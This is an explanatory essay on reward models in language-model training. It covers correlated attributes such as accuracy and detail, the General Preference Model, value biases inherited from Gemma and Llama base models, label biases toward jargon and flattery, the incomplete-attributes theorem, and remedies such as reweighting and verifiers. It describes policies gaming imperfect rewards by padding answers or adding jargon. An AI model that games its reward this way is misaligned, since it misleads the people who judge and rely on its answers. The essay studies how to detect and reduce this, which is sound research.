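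Accuracy and detail always went together in the data, but the policy can increase one without the other. Their reward weights are 0.64 for accuracy and 0.74 for detail. Suppose the same effort adds either one unit of accuracy or three units of detail. The added accuracy raises the reward by 0.64 and the added detail raises it by 2.23, so the policy learns to add detail. If the judges only cared about accuracy, the answers have not improved.

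A very light penalty on large weights would eventually bring w₂ close to zero in the first column and split the sum evenly in the second, but it adds no evidence about what judges want. Having judges compare a short accurate answer with a detailed inaccurate one would add such evidence. The differences in accuracy and detail are then 1 and −1, and the second reward model scores the inaccurate answer 0.10 higher. If 80% of judges pick the accurate answer, w₁ − w₂ must also equal 1.39, which gives weights of 1.39 and 0.

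In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) makes the same point about preference data in general. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model about refusals or formatting but not about subtle truthfulness.

### A constant attribute in the General Preference Model

An attribute that two answers share cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model, but not in the General Preference Model, which multiplies the answers' coordinates. This follows from the formula for the subspace score, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Umer and colleagues discuss it.

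Suppose that embeddings can have any length and that one subspace has detail as coordinate 1 and accuracy as coordinate 2. Its score is

s(A, B) = accuracy(A) · detail(B) − detail(A) · accuracy(B)

If every answer in the data has a detail of 1, the score is accuracy(A) − accuracy(B), so an answer with an accuracy of 0.8 beats one with 0.6 by 0.2. But if the policy raises the more accurate answer's detail to 1.5, that answer loses, because the score becomes 0.8 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.1.

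A model that used a true constant as coordinate 1, instead of detail, would fit the data equally well and ignore detail. The two are indistinguishable in training when both equal 1 in every pair. An attribute can therefore affect a General Preference Model's scores because it never varied in the data. How often trained models behave this way is an open question.

### Where the untrained preference comes from

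In a real reward model, the features are directions in a hidden state with thousands of numbers. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, using plain gradient descent. The final weights are then

w = w₀ + c₁ z₁ + c₂ z₂ + …

Here w₀ contains the starting weights, each z is the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's, and the coefficients c are positive. If an attribute moves the hidden state by d, the reward changes by

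w · d = w₀ · d + c₁ (z₁ · d) + c₂ (z₂ · d) + …

The first term is left over from before training. The others depend on how much the attribute's direction overlaps with the differences that judges compared, and the pretrained language model largely determines that overlap. An attribute that no judge considered can gain a high or low score because the language model represents it similarly to one that judges did consider. Developers usually train the whole network, which also changes the directions, but training still starts from the pretrained model.

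### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They had each model score single-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with half the versions asking for the worst thing instead. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love".

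On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

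The base models showed this pattern before any reward training. Communion words ranked higher by probability in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 3B, and agency words ranked higher in Llama. This was true of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from these two base models with identical settings on the Skywork-Reward data. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In terms of the two-feature example, the data contained some evidence about these values, but not enough to remove the influence of the starting point.

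More data helped, but reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its values too.

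These results matter for the General Preference Model because Umer and colleagues trained two versions of it on about 80,000 Skywork-Reward pairs, using one base model from each of the same two families. The subspaces in the two versions may have inherited different values from their base models. But Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers and did not train policies on the reward models they studied, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is uncertain.

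### Habits in the labels

Preference data can also teach a reward model to favor a style that merely accompanied the better answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 Skywork-Reward pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A response that used lists was chosen over one that didn't 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. ArmoRM ranked most of the pairs in the original dataset, so these preferences are largely those of another reward model, although the paper describes them as human choices.

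They then tested four reward models trained on this data. For each of five qualities (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two answers to each that differed mainly in that quality. Three people judged each pair. On average, having more of the quality correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. For lists, they differed on only about 15%, because people liked lists too.

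A small preference in the labels can produce a large effect on this test. If a reward model learned exactly the 54.4% preference for jargon, it would score the jargon version higher by log(54.4/45.6), or 0.18, and so prefer it in every pair that was otherwise equal. Bharadwaj and colleagues count which response scores higher, not by how much, so their figures can make a slight bias look strong. A policy can still exploit a slight bias by adding jargon to every answer.

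Language models used as judges have their own biases, which can pass into any preference data they label. In the same study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* (2024) separate style from substance more directly because the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, as in the deciding comparison of the two-feature example. *RM-Bench* evaluated nearly 40 reward models, and even the leading ones averaged only 46.6% accuracy on these comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

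### The incomplete-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that optimising a reward that omits some attributes can eventually do unlimited harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine receives a reward that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. They assume that:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
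- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine pushes it as high as it can go.

If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. This might be harmless if the floor is tolerable, so the main theorem adds two conditions. For any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within it, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Utility then ends at u or below, whichever attributes the reward includes and however the machine optimises it.

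Here is a small example that meets these conditions. The person's utility is a + c, the machine's reward is a alone, and the resource limit is eᵃ + eᶜ ≤ 2. Both attributes start at zero:

| Floor of c | Final a | Final c | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −5 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −10 | −9.31 |

The reward can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the machine will lower c by any amount to get closer to it. If the limit is instead a + c ≤ 0, each unit added to a takes exactly one unit from c, so the person's utility stays at zero however far the machine raises a. The compactness condition fails here because a can rise forever while c falls.

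The harm can appear after an initial gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. When the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first and then falls, ending in a net loss. Rewarding any other two of the four attributes also ends in a net loss.

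### Does splitting the reward help?

In this theorem, a proxy is incomplete because it leaves out attributes, not because it is a single score. Umer and colleagues cite the theorem when they argue that a single score is an incomplete proxy for what people want, but the person's utility in it is itself a single number, and a single reward that included all L attributes would be complete. Three subspaces that covered only three of four attributes would still be incomplete. Splitting a reward therefore helps with this problem only if the split model includes attributes that an ordinary reward model misses, and in Umer and colleagues' experiments both kinds of model learned from the same comparisons.

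The theorem also fits language model training only loosely. A policy can often improve several qualities at once, at least early on. Developers stop training before the reward reaches its maximum, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The harm from neglect also depends on the attribute, since people can tolerate even the least elegant answer but not the least safe medical advice. The theorem gives a reason to worry about long training on an incomplete reward, but it does not predict when quality will start to fall.

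Umer and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that GPRL cannot recover a quality that the preference model does not represent as a subspace. They add that normalising each subspace separately will amplify any biases the preference model has.

This amplification can be large. In the two-feature example, suppose one subspace tracked accuracy with a weight of 1.39 and another tracked detail with the leftover weight of 0.10. If accuracy and detail vary equally and independently among a group of responses, detail accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the simple sum, but half after separate normalisation. A preference that no judge expressed would then count as much as one that 80% of judges shared. The drift monitor would not correct this, because the bias is already there when training starts.

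### Gains in coding and mathematics

GPRL nevertheless improved on subjects that Umer and colleagues say neither of their datasets covers. In MT-Bench's coding category, it scored 1.00 point higher on a ten-point scale than the best method that trains in rounds. In WildBench's category for mathematics and data, it scored 2.84 points higher than GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward. Umer and colleagues attribute these gains to transfer. In their view, reinforcement learning brings out a model's reasoning ability whenever the reward distinguishes good reasoning from bad, and the subspaces seem to provide enough information for that.

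However, the Skywork-Reward data did include mathematics and coding. The original dataset has 29,657 pairs on mathematics and 8,193 on coding and debugging, together 46% of the total. Liu and colleagues included them to target abilities such as mathematics and code. From the synthetic sources that supplied these pairs, they kept the top 30% in each of the two subjects, as scored by ArmoRM, and only 10% of everything else. The gains could therefore come from direct supervision, although ranking by ArmoRM is not the same as checking answers.

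GPRL's lead over GRPO in mathematics and data was about average for WildBench, where its overall lead was 2.57 points. GPRL's coding gain on MT-Bench stands out, since its overall lead there over the same group of methods was only 0.21. But MT-Bench has just ten prompts per category, and a language model judges the answers.

A stronger test of transfer would remove the mathematics and coding pairs, retrain both reward models on the rest, and evaluate the resulting policies on problems whose answers a program can check. If GPRL still improved more than GRPO, transfer would be a much more convincing explanation.

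### Adding targeted comparisons

The most direct remedy is to add comparisons that separate the attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork-Reward pairs in which neither response had a given quality, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then trained the reward models further on pairs of the original chosen response and the rewritten rejected one, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

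Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did.

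The added pairs are likely to cause overcorrection. The quality was added to the response that was already worse, so every new pair lowers the weight on that quality, whether or not people like it. Human-labelled pairs that differ only in that quality would also show when people welcome it and how much it matters. The study collected such judgements but used them to test the reward models, not train them.

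### Reweighting existing comparisons

Developers can also give more weight to the informative comparisons they already have. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026) did this for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model and the Skywork-Reward data. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on that part of the test. They then retrained the model with weights calculated to improve its performance on the hard comparisons at the expense of the easy ones, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

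One version set targets for the three levels of difficulty. Another set 15 targets, one for each level in each of five subject areas. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

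With three targets, the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on answers in the same style hardly changed, so the reward model relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. The targets and the test both came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer check. Both versions lost accuracy on it.

Reweighting with three targets also had a side effect, as accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that deserve an answer rather than a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. A developer can investigate such failures because each weight belongs to a particular pair. But the failure also resembles the theorem's result on a small scale, since safety was not a separate target.

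The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. This suggests that much of the style bias comes from the data, unlike the differences in values between Gemma and Llama. But reweighting cannot teach a reward model what judges think of detail if no pair in the data differs in detail.

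### Labels, uncertainty and outside checks

Attribute labels give a reward model evidence that overall preference comparisons lack, and training on both has improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. But the labels cover only the attributes someone thought to name, and they cannot separate accuracy from detail if the two always rise together in the rated responses. Rating a few short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones would separate them.

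Uncertainty estimates could show a developer that evidence is missing. Zhao recommends them and an analysis of which kinds of response the comparisons cover, but tests neither. In the two-feature example, a developer could train several reward models whose weights on detail start at different values. The models would agree on pairs like those in the data and disagree about padded answers. Formenti and colleagues found that an ensemble erred more often where its members disagreed.

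There is no such warning if all the models inherited the same preference. Using different base models reduces this risk but does not remove it. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on Qwen favour communion even more strongly than those based on Gemma, so reward models from the two families could agree about a value that the preference data never addressed.

External verifiers, such as a program that runs code or checks a mathematical answer, avoid this problem because they do not depend on preference data. Umer and colleagues say that GPRL's gains in mathematics and coding are not a substitute for training with verifiers, and they did not test GPRL and verifiers together. Verifiers also leave many attributes uncovered, such as whether the explanation of a correct proof suits a beginner.

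When no program can check an attribute, a person can update the reward during training so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the person's utility as long as the included attributes matter strictly more than the omitted ones, the machine changes the world slowly enough between updates, and it does not reduce the omitted ones without gaining anything. For a reward model, the closest equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Once the policy has begun to pad some of its answers, they differ in how much detail they give, so judges' comparisons provide the evidence that the original data lacked.
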